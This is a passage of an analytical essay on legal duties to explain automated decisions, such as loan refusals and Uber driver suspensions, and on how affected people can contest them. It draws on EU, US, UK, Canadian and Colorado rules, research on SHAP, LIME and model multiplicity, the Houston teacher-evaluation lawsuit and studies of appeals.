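Breaching Article 22 can also lead to penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest penalty yet under the GDPR. The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

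The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, set out the main ground in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions. The blocks affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver could not accept rides or earn money through Uber.

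The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned events between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and the courts have not yet made a final decision. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It added that it now has human reviews and that drivers can appeal.

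The first ground has little to do with whether anyone could understand the software. A rule that blocks every driver whose average rating is below a certain number is easy to understand, but a company may still break the law if it applies the rule to people's livelihoods without human involvement. A clear explanation would have answered only the second ground.

Reviewers often accept wrong recommendations, so human involvement is not a complete remedy either. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority says in draft guidance from 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when necessary. In April 2026 the authority began consulting on draft guidance about explanations, including how specific they must be.

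In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the law behind the fine. Article 22, now an individual right, would become a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The proposal would also clarify that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Banks would then find it easier to refuse loans automatically, and applicants would rely more on explanations for protection.

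### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, has required American lenders since the 1970s to tell people why they were turned down. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant. It must either give the reasons or tell him that he can ask for them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the act applies in the same way whether a person or a program made the decision.

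The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. Regulation B expressly rules out two common evasions, saying that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or that he did not reach the required score. The bank told the loan applicant only that his score was too high, which would not satisfy American law.

The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter may therefore cite "length of credit history" without saying that the history was too short or why a short history matters.

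Lenders usually produce these letters with reason codes, which are standard phrases linked to the features of a scoring model. A program calculates how much each feature lowered the applicant's score relative to a baseline, ranks the features and prints the phrases for the top few. The commentary accepts at least two baselines: the average for applicants who only just passed and the average for all applicants.

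For a simple scorecard, the program subtracts the applicant's points for each feature from the chosen average. The loan formula also needs a way to divide the 20 extra points for the combination of marks, such as Shapley values. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with 100 others. Fifty have no marks, 30 have only high credit use, 10 have both low income and a short history, and 10 have both low income and high credit use. The people with low income and a short history score 25%, so they are the ones who only just passed.

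| Comparison | Low income | High credit use | Short history | First reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 0 | 30 | 0 | Use of existing credit |
| All 100 applicants | 19 | 13 | 4.5 | Income |

Under the first comparison, the letter would give one reason, "proportion of available credit in use". Under the second, it would list "income" first, then "proportion of available credit in use", and it might add "length of credit history". The applicant would probably respond to the first letter by paying off debts and to the second by looking for a better-paid job. He might also worry about his credit history, even though it never changes this bank's decision.

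Both letters follow a method that the commentary accepts. Neither letter would tell him that half of the harm from the two main marks came from their combination, or that removing either mark would have got him the loan. The first comparison seems better for someone who wants to know why he fell short, because it is with people the bank approved. But his reasons still depend on which other people happened to pass narrowly. If most of them had high credit use instead of low income, his letter would cite his income.

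### When the lender cannot find the reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse missing or vague reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. On this interpretation, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse credit if it cannot identify the principal reasons for the refusals.

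Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal. Under the 2023 circular, lenders cannot tick the nearest reason on the form if it does not accurately describe the real one. For example, if a lender reduced someone's credit because of the kinds of shops he used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

Circulars explain how the bureau interprets the law, and it can withdraw them without changing the law. If it did, lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the act and the regulation require them. But lenders would have more room to argue about how much detail they must give when they use a complex model.

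The 2022 circular may also be easier to satisfy than it appears. SHAP or a similar program will produce a ranking for almost any model, so a lender can nearly always say it has found the principal reasons. It is harder to establish that the ranking is right, and the two letters show that the ranking can depend on a choice the applicant never sees.

The federal duty concerns credit, and some states have tried to extend similar duties to other decisions. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. As first passed, it would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, including how the system had contributed. It would also have let people correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. The law authorised the state's attorney general to write detailed rules.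 But the legislature postponed it in 2025, before these duties had taken effect, so the original text is not evidence of how well such duties work. Rijo reports that companies using automated decision-making technology in California must meet the privacy regulator's requirements from January 2027.

### Britain and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, companies may generally automate significant decisions, except those that use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must still provide safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. For a loan application, the practical difference from EU law may be small, because an EU bank can often rely on the exception for contracts.

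The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, describes British law as patchy and confused, and calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It gives opacity as one reason why AI threatens people's rights. Another is that people often do not know an AI system is being used in a way that affects them, so they will not ask for an explanation even if they have a legal right to one. The Dutch authority's research suggests that many people are also unaware of their rights. According to PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

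The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This affects explanations too, because a bank that buys a credit model must give the applicant an answer even if only the supplier knows how the model works. The bank can protect itself by making access to that information a condition of the purchase.

Under a guideline on model risk due to take effect in May 2027, Canada's federal banking regulator will expect banks to understand and control the risks of their models, including AI models, and to treat explainability as part of this. The explanations are meant for the bank's staff and its supervisor, who can ask for technical detail that would be useless in a letter to a refused applicant. The guideline gives the applicant no right to receive them, but under Quebec's privacy law he can ask for the reasons and main factors behind a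 fully automated decision and put his case to a member of staff.

### Can a company comply without informing anyone?

Critics of explainable AI doubt that technical explanations give people what these laws are supposed to provide. Bordt and colleagues warn that a company can choose the explanation that suits it, and Freiesleben and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that an explanation may not reveal whether the model was wrong about a particular person. A bank could therefore send every refused applicant the output of an explanation program and consider its legal duty done.

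The objection is strong against the American rules. A lender can comply with a letter of a few words, need not say how a feature affected the decision, and can choose between comparisons that produce different reasons. The letter still has some value, because an applicant who reads "income" and knows that he earns a good salary learns that something may be wrong with his file. But he learns this only if the program includes income on the list.

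It is weaker against the European judgment, which concerned this kind of empty compliance. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a short statement in plain words, and its mention of "equal weighting" may have seemed reassuring. The Austrian court rejected the statement because it didn't help her understand her score, and the Court of Justice then required an account of what the company had actually done. A bank that sent a list of SHAP values without explaining the comparison behind them would probably fail the same test, since few applicants could understand the list.

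CK discovered the problem only because the good score she received contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a false explanation that matched the refusal, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Even with such a clear contradiction, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in her favour and the judgment that set out what the company had to explain, and few people would fight that long over a contract worth €10 a month.

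Regulators could check banks' refusal letters without waiting for complaints. They could test whether the letters are intelligible by showing them to ordinary people and asking which changes to the application would have led to approval. They could also test whether the letters are true by taking a sample of refused applications, making the changes the letters mention and running the bank's model again. Both tests are fairly cheap, and neither requires the bank to publish its formula.

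## Can an imperfect explanation support a successful challenge?

Even if the bank's letter is true and easy to understand, the refused applicant may still think the bank made a mistake. To get the refusal reversed, he has to convince the bank or someone who can overrule it. The GDPR gives him a right to contest an automated refusal but barely describes what that involves. Freiesleben and colleagues developed a theory of which arguments should succeed, and it begins with what makes a decision wrong.

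### When is a decision wrong?

Under their theory, the bank must meet its own standards. Applicants and banks are likely to settle most disputes by negotiation, where a bank can't easily dismiss an argument based on principles it already accepts.

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. "Normatively" refers here only to the bank's aim and does not imply that the aim is morally right.

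A decision is epistemically correct, meaning right on the evidence, if it applies the bank's limit to the true probability of default among people with the applicant's true features. The bank's actual decision uses its model's estimate and the features on file instead. For the loan, this gives three rules:

- normatively correct: approve if he would repay
- epistemically correct: approve if P(default | his true features) ≤ 30%
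- actual: approve if the model's estimate from his recorded features ≤ 30%

The rules can give different results. If the model's estimate of a 55% risk of default is accurate, refusing him is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively incorrect if he is one of the 45 in 100 who would repay. If the true risk is 20%, refusing him is epistemically incorrect, even if he later loses his job and defaults.

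Freiesleben and colleagues rank what a challenger might establish, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What the challenger establishes | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | He would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic | His true features put his risk within the limit | A wrong record, or equally good models that disagree |
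| "Somewhere contestable" | The bank would decide wrongly about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with common sense |
| "Somewhere inaccurate" | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar features | A LIME result that conflicts with common sense |

If the bank has recorded the applicant's features correctly, an epistemic error about him is also an error about someone with similar features, since he is such a person. But an error about someone with similar features need not be an error about him, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues think that common explanation methods can't get a decision reversed.

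### Explanations that conflict with common sense

Many scholars hope that explanations will help people by revealing that a model behaves absurdly. Freiesleben and colleagues found an apparent example in a decision tree they trained on records of German loan applicants. The tree rejected one person's application for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

One common-sense rule is that very similar people should get the same decision. If that rule holds for the applicant and his counterfactual, the model must be wrong about one of them, but not necessarily about him. Suppose a bank approves anyone who is more than 50% likely to repay. The applicant's true chance is 20% and a similar person's is 26%, so the bank should refuse both. A model that doubles these chances would refuse the applicant at 40% and approve the other person at 52%, so the error the counterfactual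 reveals is the other person's approval.

The rule itself often fails. Any limit separates some people who are almost identical, such as applicants with true risks of 29.9% and 30.1%. Counterfactuals tend to pick out such pairs. A lender may also have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

But when the rule holds, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, which seems to be more than the "very weak signal" that Freiesleben and colleagues describe. Their examples show that the applicant's own refusal may be correct, but not that it usually is. The German applicant could also make the stronger argument that, if smaller loans are safer, a bank that stands by its approval of 1,382 must approve 1,344 too. The bank could defend its refusal only by admitting that approving the larger loan would be wrong. However, the example comes from a deliberately overfitted decision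 tree that was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

LIME can conflict with the common-sense rule that a change in one feature should always push the estimate in the expected direction. For the German applicant, LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict reveals a wrong estimate somewhere nearby if three conditions hold. The rule must be true, LIME's artificial cases must vary each feature independently, and LIME's formula must fit the model closely enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the term with the surprising sign. Without this last condition, the surprising sign might come from LIME's poor fit.

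A bank can make the right decision about everyone similar to an applicant even if its model's estimates are too high and move in the wrong direction. Suppose that these people have a 60% chance of repaying, the model estimates 80%, and the bank requires more than 50%. The bank approves all of them, which is correct because their actual chance of repaying is also above 50%.

An Anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the model's decision in similar cases. In the German data, a smaller tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a certain kind of checking account and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. Someone might object that a long loan is acceptable if the borrower has enough savings. Ten of the 83 did, so if the objection is right, the tree was wrong to refuse them.

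The proof about Anchors includes an example where a conflict between an Anchor and a common-sense rule does not settle the applicant's own case, because he meets the Anchor's conditions but not the rule's. If he met both, and the rule really gave sufficient grounds for approval, the refusal would be wrong in his case. But he could show this from the rule and his features alone, so the Anchor would still not be what won his challenge.

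Freiesleben and colleagues examined only these three methods and three kinds of common-sense rule. They believe their conclusion extends to other methods but have not proved it.

### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

A mistake in the file is the simplest of their three grounds for reversal. The bank's records may be out of date or belong to someone else with the same name. The applicant must prove the correct value, and using it must change the model's decision. The table compares two such corrections with the other grounds.

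| What the applicant shows | Estimated default risk | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| His credit history is not short | 50% instead of 55% | The refusal stands |
| His credit use is not high | 25% instead of 55% | The bank should approve him |
| An equally accurate model disagrees | 28% from that model, 55% from the bank's | One of the two models is wrong about him |
| His insurer will refund a hospital bill | The model has no input for this | Someone has to judge |

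If the record wrongly shows a short history, the applicant should still get it corrected, since another lender may give that error more weight. But he can't tell which correction would reverse the refusal unless the bank runs the model again or lets him run it.

The argument for reversal assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right data. If it doesn't, correcting the record might lead to a wrong approval. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a bank could hardly raise this objection without casting doubt on its own model. Lenders would probably accept a challenge based on incorrect data more readily than one based on the other grounds, because correcting the data doesn't require them to change the model or the limit.

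### Equally good models that disagree

The applicant's second possible ground is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers that start training. Suppose the bank repeats its procedure with different random numbers and gets a model that is just as accurate overall but scores the applicant at 28%. This could happen if few past borrowers had all three of his marks, because errors about such people would barely affect a model's overall accuracy.

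Suppose that 6 of 10 equally good models refuse him and 4 approve him. If he should be approved, six are wrong, and if he should be refused, four are. So at least four are wrong in either case. In general, as long as his features are correct:

share of models that are wrong about him ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This result is sound. The count shows that the outcome depended on a choice that had nothing to do with him. It doesn't show whether he should be approved, so it doesn't mean that the bank's refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

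That is a good reason to look at his case again, but not necessarily to approve him. The bank could average the two estimates, 55% and 28%, and get 41.5%, which is still above its limit. If equally supported models have an equal claim to be right, as Freiesleben and colleagues say, the bank has no more reason to prefer the second model than the first.

They want people to be told how much the models disagree about them. Whoever selects the comparison models must choose them at random and without looking at the person's features. Otherwise the applicant or the bank could search for models that support their own side. Comparing too few models can also hide disagreement. If half of all equally good models would approve the applicant, two chosen at random will agree half of the time.

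Lenders would probably resist this ground for a challenge most. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a bank would have to train several models, all of which might have to meet strict fairness and accountability standards. A bank that will not reverse decisions because its models disagree could still use the disagreement to choose which refusals a person should review.

### Facts the model never saw

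The refund of the applicant's hospital bill is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, meaning evidence that would change the decision if the bank considered it. His record is correct, but his risk may be much lower than it suggests. The argument relies on the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them.

Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, if the bank uses the evidence perfectly. However, their proof assumes that refusing a good borrower is as serious an error as approving a bad one, which suits a limit of 50% but not 30%.

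Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 30%. If 100 applicants each have a 28% risk, it approves them all and 28 default. New evidence then separates them into 50 people with a 16% risk and 50 with a 40% risk. The bank now refuses the second group, although 30 of them would have repaid. It approves the first group, and 8 of them default. Wrong decisions have risen from 28 to 38, but the bank is better off, because a 30% limit makes sense only if a default costs it about 2.3 times what a repaid loan earns. More evidence therefore helps if errors are weighted by their cost.

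The proof also concerns evidence the bank has about everyone. An applicant who challenges a decision will mention the refund but perhaps not that his employer is about to close. The bank has no model for estimating how much a particular letter should change his score, so he has to argue for the change himself. Lenders might accept this ground when a document is easy to verify and clearly undermines a mark, but they could reasonably refuse to reconsider every personal story at length.

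Freiesleben and colleagues admit that answering such submissions could be expensive, and that letting people query a model could expose business secrets. But they argue that the right to contest a decision may be meaningless without this evidence, and that an institution that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Their theory works best if both sides want an accurate result, but an applicant who expects to default may still want the loan. They leave open who should provide the evidence and mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

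### What a weaker explanation can still do

An explanation may help someone prepare a challenge even if it isn't enough to win one. If the bank's letter mentions high credit use, the applicant can look there first for a wrong record or a circumstance like the hospital bill. Huang and Grote point out that the burden of finding the error falls on him, so leads are valuable even if they often turn out to be false.

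Explanations can also show that a decision depended on a forbidden factor, such as race, which may by itself be grounds for a complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections out of their theory, so their results do not count against this use of explanations.

Evidence that a decision was wrong, without showing which one, can matter more to a group than to one person. Suppose a regulator finds 100 separate pairs of real applicants who were so alike that both members of each pair should have received the same decision, but the bank approved one and refused the other. The bank must have made at least 100 wrong decisions. No refused applicant can prove from this alone that his own refusal was wrong, but the regulator has good grounds to make the bank fix its model and review all 100 refusals. Applicants who have only their own letters could not discover this pattern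 unless they compared them.

### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston jointly challenged a scoring system without proving that any particular score was wrong. Starting in 2011, their school district rated many of them with a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model calculated the difference between the growth in a teacher's students' test scores and the state average, then divided that difference by a measure of its uncertainty. The district put teachers who scored below −2 in the lowest of five categories. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain at most 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

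The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) whether teachers at risk of dismissal could check their scores. The district had given them a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them. But SAS kept its equations and software secret, even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

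Finding a mistake might not have helped either. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

The Houston judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their samples, and an appeal court held that they should have had a chance to have the samples tested independently, even though they had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director. The judge reasoned that the teachers were in a similar position, because they could not learn from a description of the general method whether someone had entered the wrong data or made a mistake in the software.

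The district argued that the teachers could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but wrote that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". Under that remedy, SAS could keep its secrets, but the district would have to stop dismissing teachers based on scores they could not check.

The judge refused the district's request to dismiss the due-process claim without a trial, but the parties settled in October 2017 without a final judgment that the district had broken the law. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them.

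The teachers' other constitutional claims failed. They had argued that the scores were volatile and biased against certain groups, including teachers of English-language learners and high-achieving students (Education Week, 2017). The judge replied that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", so a poor measure could be constitutional if it was rational. The teachers did have a strong claim, however, because it was impossible to check how the scores were calculated.

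The case is of limited help to the loan applicant, because the constitutional protection applies to public bodies and the teachers had a protected interest in their jobs. Still, it suggests a useful test for any explanation, which is whether the person affected can use it to check the result. If the bank gives him its five-number formula and his record, he can recalculate his 55% and check each mark. A list of SHAP values would not let him do this, even if every value were right.

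### What people need before they object

Most people would not know how to use such evidence without help. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. They based their scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not put into use, to estimate the probability that a reported property was an illegal holiday rental.

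Each participant read a fictional letter accusing them of renting illegally. It warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and said they could object by phone within six weeks. They then saw an information sheet about the system's purpose, data and accuracy. It also listed features with SHAP-style scores. The researchers asked what they would challenge, how, and what else they needed to know.

Participants wanted help from other people at every stage. They wanted to discuss the information with officials and outsiders such as lawyers, get support from the city and from others in the same position, and know who was responsible for what. This is evidence against a system in which the bank sends an explanation and waits for the applicant to write back. The study was small, and no participant faced a real penalty. Many participants had backgrounds in fields such as computer science, engineering and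 law, so other people may need more help.

More help can conflict with other things people want. In an earlier study, Yurrita, Draws and their colleagues found tensions between giving people more information and helping them understand it, between human involvement and speed, and between considering personal circumstances and treating everyone consistently. The hospital bill is an example of the last tension, because the bank would have to depart from its usual rule to take the refund into account.

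### When an explanation discourages an appeal

An explanation can also make people less likely to object. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others received one of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales.

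Participants' average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation.

The researchers present this as evidence that explanations can strengthen trust in courts. People may have trusted the court more because they saw that the ruling had good grounds and that an appeal would be pointless. Or they may only have felt reassured, in which case any polite explanation would have had the same effect. Reassurance is a serious possibility because feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

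We can't tell from the total number of appeals whether explanations help people decide when to appeal or discourage everyone equally. Suppose a court makes 80 correct and 20 wrong rulings. Without explanations, half of the people in each group appeal, so there are 40 appeals against correct rulings and 10 against wrong ones. With explanations, the total falls from 50 to 40. If 22 of those appeals are against correct rulings and 18 are against wrong ones, the explanations have helped people decide when to appeal. If the numbers are 32 and 8, they have discouraged everyone equally, and two more wrong rulings go unchallenged. Researchers could test this by putting a detectable mistake, such as a wrong date, in some of the imagined rulings. A good explanation should make people more likely to appeal against those.

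Reassurance can have value. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the value of a challenge in correcting errors from its value in respecting a person's dignity, and an explanation might make someone feel respected even if it reveals no error. But if the explanation leads her to accept a mistake she could have corrected, the court gains her trust while she is left worse off.

People may also behave differently when they have lost a real case. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted handling had affected people whose own legal matters were at stake in the UK.

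### Records, access and a reviewer who can say yes

The bank must be able to reconstruct a decision before anyone can review it. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, settings or thresholds. If an applicant complains in autumn about a refusal in spring, the bank's staff may test a different model without realising it. They should therefore keep the features, model version, threshold and output for each decision, and note anything a loan officer considered at the time.

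The loan applicant then needs his record, along with reasons specific enough to check. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a graduate student's comment on draft rules in Colorado, gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer says instead that it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or what it inferred from her experience. The loan applicant could likewise test whether correcting a mark would reverse the refusal, using a few of the "what if" queries that Huang and Grote propose.

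*Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, asks whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision. A bank that runs the same model on the same file will usually get the same result. The reviewer must therefore be able to correct the record, consult other models, consider new evidence and approve the loan herself. Reviewers often accept wrong recommendations, so it may help if she assesses the applicant's evidence before she sees his score. The Colorado comment also asks for protection from avoidable harm during a review, which would matter more to a teacher facing dismissal than to most loan applicants.

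The reviewer should answer each point the applicant raised and record her reasons. If she approves the loan because his insurer will refund the hospital bill, the bank can then treat the next applicant who is waiting for a refund the same way.
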